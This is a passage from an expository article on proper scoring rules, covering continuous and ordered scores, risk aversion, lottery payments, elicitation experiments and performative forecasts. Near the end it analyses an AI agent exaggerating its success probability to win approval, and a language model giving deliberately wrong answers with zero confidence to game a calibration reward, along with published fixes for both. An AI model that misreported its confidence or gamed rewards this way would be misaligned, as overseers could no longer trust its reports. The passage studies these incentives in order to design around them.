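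A designer who knows how people will use the forecasts can choose the weights directly. One family gives each threshold q a weight proportional to q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1). Changing α and β shifts the emphasis between low and high thresholds, and the rule stays strictly proper. Setting both to 1 gives the quadratic rule, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic rule. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this family to score AI agents on the probability they give of completing a task.

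Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, derive the weights from the calculation that will use the probabilities. To estimate the effect of a treatment from observational data, statisticians often divide each person's outcome by the estimated probability of the treatment that person received. A small error in a probability near 0 can then make the estimate badly wrong. The paper derives a bound on the final error and uses its curvature around each true probability as the weight. As the probability q approaches 0, this weight grows like 1/q³, much faster than the weight for the logarithmic score. On a standard set of simulated problems, neural networks trained with this rule beat those trained with the logarithmic score in 95 of 96 comparisons, and gradient boosting, another common method, did better with the rule in 62 of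 96. The weight matches the final error only for small mistakes, so the method offers no guarantee when the model is far off.

Often the designer isn't sure which thresholds matter. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, starts with several plausible distributions of thresholds and a fixed total weight. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee sets the weight at each threshold by the highest of the distributions there, scaled to fit the total and kept above a chosen minimum. In one example, this reduced the largest possible ratio of decision loss to score loss from 1.75 under the quadratic rule to 1.22. The models Sharma then trained showed no such clear gain. The ordinary logarithmic score gave the lowest decision losses when the model could represent the true probabilities, and the new rule did about as well as the quadratic one when it could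 not. A better guarantee is therefore a weak reason to expect better forecasts.

Some users want a rule that never scores a wrong classification better than a right one. The Brier score doesn't guarantee this. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) cites a correct three-way forecast with a penalty of 0.653 and an incorrect one, (0.51, 0.49, 0), with a penalty of 0.520. Adding a fixed penalty for wrong classifications solves the problem. With three classes, it only has to exceed 1/6, which is a quarter of the penalty published earlier. The rule stays strictly proper if ties for the most likely class are broken in a fixed way, because the added penalty is a version of the zero-one score, which is proper. In Ahmadian's experiments, though, any benefit for choosing between models was indistinguishable from noise.

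With more than two categories, a decision may involve more than one threshold. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) considers someone who checks possible answers one at a time, starting with the highest ratio of probability to cost, and bases the penalty on the total cost of the search. The rule is strictly proper if the costs are uncertain enough that the ratio of any two could be any positive number.

### Ordered categories

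Suppose the categories are light, moderate and heavy rain, and heavy rain falls. One forecast was (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and the other was (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The first seems better because it put most of the remaining probability on the neighboring category. But the two forecasts get equal logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores, since none of these scores depends on the order of the categories.

Epstein's *ranked probability score* of 1969 corrects this by turning the forecast into a series of yes/no forecasts. For each cutoff k, let Rₖ be the reported probability that the outcome falls in category k or below, and let Oₖ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the sum of the quadratic penalties:

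Σ (Rₖ − Oₖ)², for k = 1 to m − 1

In the example, both O₁ and O₂ are 0. The first forecast has cumulative probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, for a penalty of 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37. The second has 0.5 and 0.6, for a penalty of 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.

An honest forecaster minimizes the expected value of every term at once, so the rule is proper. It is strictly proper because the cumulative probabilities determine the probability of each category. The loss from a misreport is the sum of the squared differences between the cumulative probabilities of belief and report. This loss is symmetric in belief and report, so the Brier score isn't the only symmetric rule when there are three or more categories.

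The drawback of the ranked score is that a forecast can score better despite giving less probability to what happened. If the third category occurs, a forecast of (0.1, 0.55, 0.35) has a penalty of 0.43, better than the 0.61 for (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). This is reasonable if a near miss is worth something to the user, as when someone who prepared for moderate rain copes better with heavy rain than someone who prepared for light rain. The case is weaker for football, where a draw lies between a home win and an away win. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked score there. It suggests testing whether the ranked score can tell a perfect forecaster from an imperfect one in fewer matches than other rules, as it should if sensitivity to distance is useful.

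### Quantities

For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the forecast may be a probability density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range. The linear score is then the height of the curve at the temperature that occurs, and it is improper for the same reason as before. Suppose the forecaster's belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. Reporting it honestly scores 0.056 on average. The forecaster could instead report that the temperature is certain to fall between 17.5 and 22.5 degrees, with every value in that range equally likely. That curve has a height of 0.2 over a range to which the forecaster really gives a 38% chance, so it scores 0.077 on average. A still narrower report would score higher.

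Taking the logarithm of the height makes the rule strictly proper. But some quantities have no ordinary density. Rainfall, for example, has a substantial chance of being exactly zero. Rounded data cause a related problem. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which entrants could raise their logarithmic scores by putting very tall, narrow spikes on the values that the data could take.

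The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, avoids densities by extending Epstein's idea to every possible threshold. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, imagine an experimenter who picks a threshold y and applies the quadratic rule to the event that the quantity is at most y. A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold does best to be honest about all of them. To keep the payment from depending on an arbitrary choice, the experimenter adds up the penalties over all thresholds. If R(y) is the reported probability that the quantity is at most y, and O(y) is 1 if the actual value x is at most y and 0 otherwise, the penalty is

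∫ (R(y) − O(y))² dy

Honesty minimizes the expected penalty at each threshold and therefore minimizes the total. The rule is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. (The journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, appeared in 1976 and is the usual citation.)

The same penalty has a form that is easier to compute:

E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the reported distribution and E is the average. To connect the two forms, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. A draw X and the outcome x lie on opposite sides of y with probability R + O − 2RO, and two draws do so with probability 2R(1 − R). Subtracting half the second from the first leaves R² − 2RO + O, which equals (R − O)² because O is always 0 or 1.

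| Forecast | Penalty if 20 occurs | Penalty if 30 occurs | Expected penalty under the normal belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 20, standard deviation 5 | 1.17 | 7.26 | 2.82 |
| Exactly 20 | 0 | 10 | 3.99 |

A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error. The normal forecast scores worse than the point forecast if the temperature is exactly 20, but better if it is 30. A forecaster who believes the normal forecast expects a better score from reporting it. Without the subtracted term, the honest report would have an expected penalty of 5.64, and the forecaster would do better to name a single number.

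Meteorologists use the CRPS more than any other rule for quantities. It is in the same units as the quantity, it lets them compare point forecasts with probabilistic ones, and it works directly on a set of simulated outcomes, the form many weather forecasts take. It also penalizes large misses less severely than the logarithmic score does. For a normally distributed forecast, the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the size of a large miss, while the logarithmic penalty grows with the square of that size.

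One drawback is that the penalties scale with the spread of the quantity. If rainfall is ten times as variable in one town as in another, honest forecasts for the more variable town receive penalties ten times as large, and an average over both towns mostly reflects that town. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version of the rule, by Bolin and Wallin, that corrects for this.

A designer who cares most about heat waves can multiply the penalty at each threshold y by a weight w(y) before adding the penalties up. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) notes that the result is proper, and strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere. The weight has to depend only on the threshold, because multiplying the whole penalty by a larger number on days that turn out hot would make the rule improper, like the employer's double penalty for rainy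 days.

For several quantities at once, such as the wind speed at ten airports, Gneiting and Raftery's *energy score* replaces the absolute differences with distances between lists of numbers, raised to a power β between 0 and 2. It is strictly proper if the average of the distances raised to β is finite. At β = 2 it is no longer strictly proper, because the penalty depends only on the reported mean. The energy score changes little when a forecast is wrong about how the quantities move together. Scheuerer and Hamill's *variogram score* addresses this by scoring the differences between pairs of quantities, but it isn't strictly proper, because a forecast that is 5 knots too high at every airport still gets the differences right.

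## When a proper rule fails to produce honest reports

A proper rule makes honesty the best choice for a forecaster who wants the highest expected score, has no other stake in the report, cannot influence the event and receives the score as calculated. Real forecasters often don't meet all of these conditions.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

Suppose an employer pays 1 − (r − x)² dollars for a rain forecast, and the forecaster believes 0.7. An honest report earns $0.91 if it rains and $0.51 if it doesn't. A report of 0.65 earns about $0.88 or $0.58. The average falls by only a quarter of a cent, while the gap between the two payments shrinks from 40 cents to 30. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer that. If the forecaster values money by its square root, for example, the best report is the one that maximizes

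0.7√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3√(1 − r²)

which is about 0.65.

In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) show that under the usual rules for yes/no events, risk aversion moves every report toward ½ unless the belief is 0, ½ or 1, and greater risk aversion moves it further. With more than two outcomes, the reported probabilities are more alike than the beliefs, but they don't all move toward equal shares. In one example using the logarithmic score, beliefs of (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) become reports of about (0.35, 0.14, 0.51), so the first probability rises past one third.

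This can mislead a decision maker. Suppose a project fails only if the third outcome happens. If the same forecaster believes all three outcomes are equally likely, they report a 0.33 chance of failure. If their beliefs are instead (0.7, 0, 0.3), they report a 0.40 chance, which is higher even though they believe failure is less likely.

The economists Healy and Kagel recount that Savage offered two solutions, paying small amounts or paying in chances of winning a prize. Small payments help if the forecaster thinks of them as a tiny change in total wealth. But the square-root forecaster above, who considers only the payment, would still report 0.65 if the employer paid in cents instead of dollars. Adding a fixed $10 to the original payment works better and raises the report to 0.696.

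A designer who knows the forecaster's utility function u can also cancel its effect. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (*Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, 2010) note that if S is proper for someone who is indifferent to risk, then u⁻¹(S) is proper for someone with utility u. For the forecaster with square-root utility, the employer would pay the square of the score. But u is hard to learn, because measurements of risk aversion are noisy and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite evidence that risk aversion changes with mood.

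Savage pointed out, in discussing multiple-choice exams, that the choice of question also affects whether reports are honest. A risk-averse student who thinks three answers are equally likely will report all three probabilities honestly, but will shade the report if the exam only asks whether the first answer is right. If the student's probabilities are instead ½, ¼ and ¼, the student will shade the three-way report but answer the yes/no question honestly.

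### Paying in lottery chances

Under Savage's other solution, the score is the probability of winning a fixed prize. With the quadratic reward, a forecaster who reports 0.7 gets a 91% chance of the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it doesn't. Expected utility is proportional to the overall chance of winning, however the forecaster feels about money, so an honest report is best. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) gave the method its usual name and showed that it can work even for some people who don't maximize expected utility. The method can't use the full logarithmic score, because no probability corresponds to a score of minus infinity.

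Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, compared the two forms of payment. Participants watched a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and reported the probability that a ball drawn from it would be red. The quadratic rule paid 68 of them up to $50 in cash and gave the other 70 a chance of winning $50. Each person answered only one question.

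The cash group's reports were on average 14.2 percentage points from 50%, compared with 18.7 for the lottery group, as expected if risk aversion pulled the cash reports toward 50%. The lottery group's reports were also closer to the true share of red balls, with an average error of 12.8 points compared with 15.2 for the cash group. When the researchers corrected the cash reports for estimated risk aversion, they found no statistically significant difference from the lottery reports. But each session had fewer than 20 people per group, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

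### What happens when people see the incentives

If lottery payment works as intended, showing people exactly how their report affects their chances should not make them less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* with about 60 students in each group. The experimenters told each student the chance that the selected urn was red rather than blue, such as 2 in 10, and asked the student to report it. Since the students already knew the right answer, any other report counted as false. The experimenters told every group that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

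| Further information about the incentives | False reports |
|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| A description of the payment procedure, without numbers | 24.5% |
| None | 21.7% |

The students who saw the numbers made nearly twice as many false reports as those who saw none, and they tended to err toward 50%. After each round, students in another group saw only the chance of winning they had earned, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

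Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain this, since the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports. Some students wrote that they liked reporting 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. For a student who knows the probability is 80%, an honest report gives an overall chance of 84%, but that is harder to see because it combines a 96% chance in one case with a 36% chance in the other. With the calculator, reports were no longer pulled toward the middle, but many were still false.

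In a further test, the researchers dropped the forecasting question and asked 162 people to choose directly among the pairs of lotteries. Most didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance.

Errors like these can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men put their own chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. With the incentives spelled out, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

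Later work disagrees about how general the problem is. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the middle. Healy and Kagel, who had teams discuss their reports by chat, found very little misreporting on easy questions and little sign of deliberate manipulation. They attribute the errors on hard questions to confusion. When they repeated the 2022 experiment, the results depended on the screen design, which suggests that a designer should test the actual interface before relying on the rule.

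Researchers also disagree about whether such payments are worthwhile. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found that people paid a flat fee reported known probabilities as accurately, on average, as people under two incentivized methods, and took less time. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that incentivized methods require significantly more mental effort. But Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, found that paying for accuracy changed people's inflation forecasts and reduced their tendency to guess too high. Thinking harder may improve an inflation forecast, unlike a report of a probability the experimenter has just supplied.

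### Small misreports cost almost nothing

Under the quadratic rule, misreporting by 0.05 lowers the expected score by 0.0025. In the urn experiment, a misreport of 0.10 lowered the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, or 8 cents on average. Slight confusion or a wish to play safe can easily outweigh that loss.

A designer can strengthen the incentive by asking only whether the belief exceeds a threshold that matters, such as 30%, as Danz and colleagues suggest. The designer then learns only which side of the threshold the forecaster is on. In the ticket construction, this puts all the tickets at one price. With as many tickets as the quadratic rule contains, a forecaster who believes 0.2 and claims to be above 0.3 loses 0.2 on average, compared with 0.01 for reporting 0.3 instead of 0.2 under the quadratic rule.

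### Experts who care about the decision

A division head who forecasts demand for a new product may want the company to develop it, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier (2012) shows in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that the company can remove this incentive by paying a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the division head. If development is worth $1,000 to the division head, the company deducts $1,000 when it goes ahead, so the division head's total gain is the proper score. The company doesn't have to reveal in advance how it will decide, as long as it promises to make the right deduction afterward.

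The expert may refuse to take part, since the payment after the deduction can be negative. The company also has to know what the decision is worth to the expert. Boutilier proves that a small mistake about this value creates only a small gain from lying. But small misreports lower the expert's expected score so little that this gain can still justify a misreport much larger than the mistake. Under the quadratic rule, a deduction that is too small by 0.01 leaves the expert with enough of a stake in the decision to justify a misreport of up to 0.1.

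Sometimes the designer can't make deductions at all. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026, *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*) consider an agent, such as an AI system, that reports its chance of success and needs approval before it can act. The principal wants to approve the agent if that chance is at least 0.4. The agent receives a quadratic score for accuracy, and approval is worth another 0.09 to it. If the principal approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent that believes its chance is 0.2 will report 0.4, because doing so lowers its expected score by 0.04 but gains it approval worth 0.09.

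Instead, the principal can set the approval threshold at 0.7. Reporting 0.7 while believing p lowers an agent's expected score by (0.7 − p)², which is at most 0.09 when p is between 0.4 and 0.7. All agents in that range therefore report 0.7. Those above it report honestly, and for those below 0.4, exaggerating isn't worth the loss. The principal approves exactly the right agents, even though many reports are false.

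This works for every strictly proper score, though the right bar depends on the score and on the value of approval. If approval is worth only 0.04, a bar of 0.7 turns away agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5. If it is worth more than 0.36, no bar is high enough, because some agents with beliefs below 0.4 will report even 1 to get it. Even with the right bar, anyone else who sees a report of 0.7 learns only that the agent's belief is between 0.4 and 0.7.

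### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose a prominent analyst publishes a probability r that a bank will fail, and worried depositors react, making the actual probability of failure 0.36 + 0.4r. A report of 0.6 would be accurate, because publishing it makes the probability 0.6. Its expected quadratic penalty is 0.240. But if the analyst reports 0.8, the probability becomes 0.68 and the expected penalty falls to 0.232, because the less accurate report makes the outcome easier to predict.

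In general, let p(r) be the probability of the event after the forecaster reports r. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

r − p(r) = p′(r) · G′(r) / G″(r)

The left side is the error in the report. It is larger when the report has more influence on the event, and smaller when G curves sharply compared with its slope. For the bank, the quadratic rule gives an error of 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.12. The rule built from G(p) = e^(20p) reduces the error to 0.02, with a report of about 0.63. But its incentives are hundreds of millions of times stronger near 1 than near 0, so a forecaster who thinks the event unlikely has almost no reason to be careful.

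*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) proves that a suitable rule can make the error as small as one likes for yes/no events if the forecaster's influence on the outcome is bounded, and that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

Neither result covers a forecaster who can directly affect the event, for example by spreading rumors about the bank. Boutilier describes work by Shi and colleagues on experts who can change the outcome after forecasting. When several such experts forecast in turn, each needs a separate payment not to interfere.

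### Language models that grade their own answers

A language model that answers a question and states its confidence controls the event it is forecasting, because it chooses the answer. Training that rewards only accurate confidence can therefore favor bad answers. If the model gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports a confidence of 0, its quadratic penalty is 0. If it gives its best guess, which has a 20% chance of being right, and honestly reports 0.2, its expected penalty is 0.16.

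Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 to the score for a correct answer. The deliberately wrong answer still scores 0, while the honest guess now scores 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right, reported honestly, has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p. Their theorem states that for any given answer, the honest confidence earns the highest expected reward, and that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most.

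The same bonus doesn't work with the logarithmic score. The 20% guess then has an expected reward of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, which is lower than that of the deliberately wrong answer. The same is true of every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. To prevent this, the bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty for reporting 0 and turning out to be right. That extra penalty is 1 under the quadratic rule but infinite under the logarithmic rule.

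In the experiments, training with the combined reward made stated confidence match actual success rates more closely, without reducing accuracy. This held for the kinds of questions used in training and for other kinds. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, made the match worse. The theorem describes only the behavior that would earn the most reward, so experiments are needed to show that training moves a model toward it.

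### Prizes and skill scores

A prize for the best score changes forecasters' incentives even if the scoring rule is proper. Suppose two forecasters both believe the probability of rain is 0.7. If both report 0.7, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster wins if it rains, and so has a 70% chance of the prize. The other then has a reason to report a still higher number, and both end up reporting 1. Neither gains by returning to 0.7, because the lower report wins only if it stays dry.

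The organizer can restore honesty by drawing lots. If scores run from 0 to 1, let a forecaster's chance of winning be

½ + ½ · (own score − rival's score)

The rival's score is beyond the forecaster's control, so the best report is again the one with the highest expected score. With the quadratic reward, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski and colleagues, 2018) extends this to many forecasters and many events by holding a draw for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most draws. The proof that honest reporting is optimal requires the events to be independent. The draws also add luck, so the best forecaster is likely to win only when there are many events.

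Skill scores distort the incentives by dividing a forecaster's penalty by that of a reference forecast. Suppose the reference always gives a 0.3 chance of rain. Its quadratic penalty is 0.49 on a rainy day and 0.09 on a dry day, so dividing by it makes the forecaster's errors on dry days count more than five times as much as those on rainy days. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and is judged on a single day gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3. Fixing the reference forecast in advance doesn't remove the distortion, because the reference's penalty still depends on the weather.

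Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. When there are only a few, the designer can subtract the reference penalty instead of dividing by it. The result still shows whether the forecaster beat the reference, and subtracting doesn't change the forecaster's incentives.
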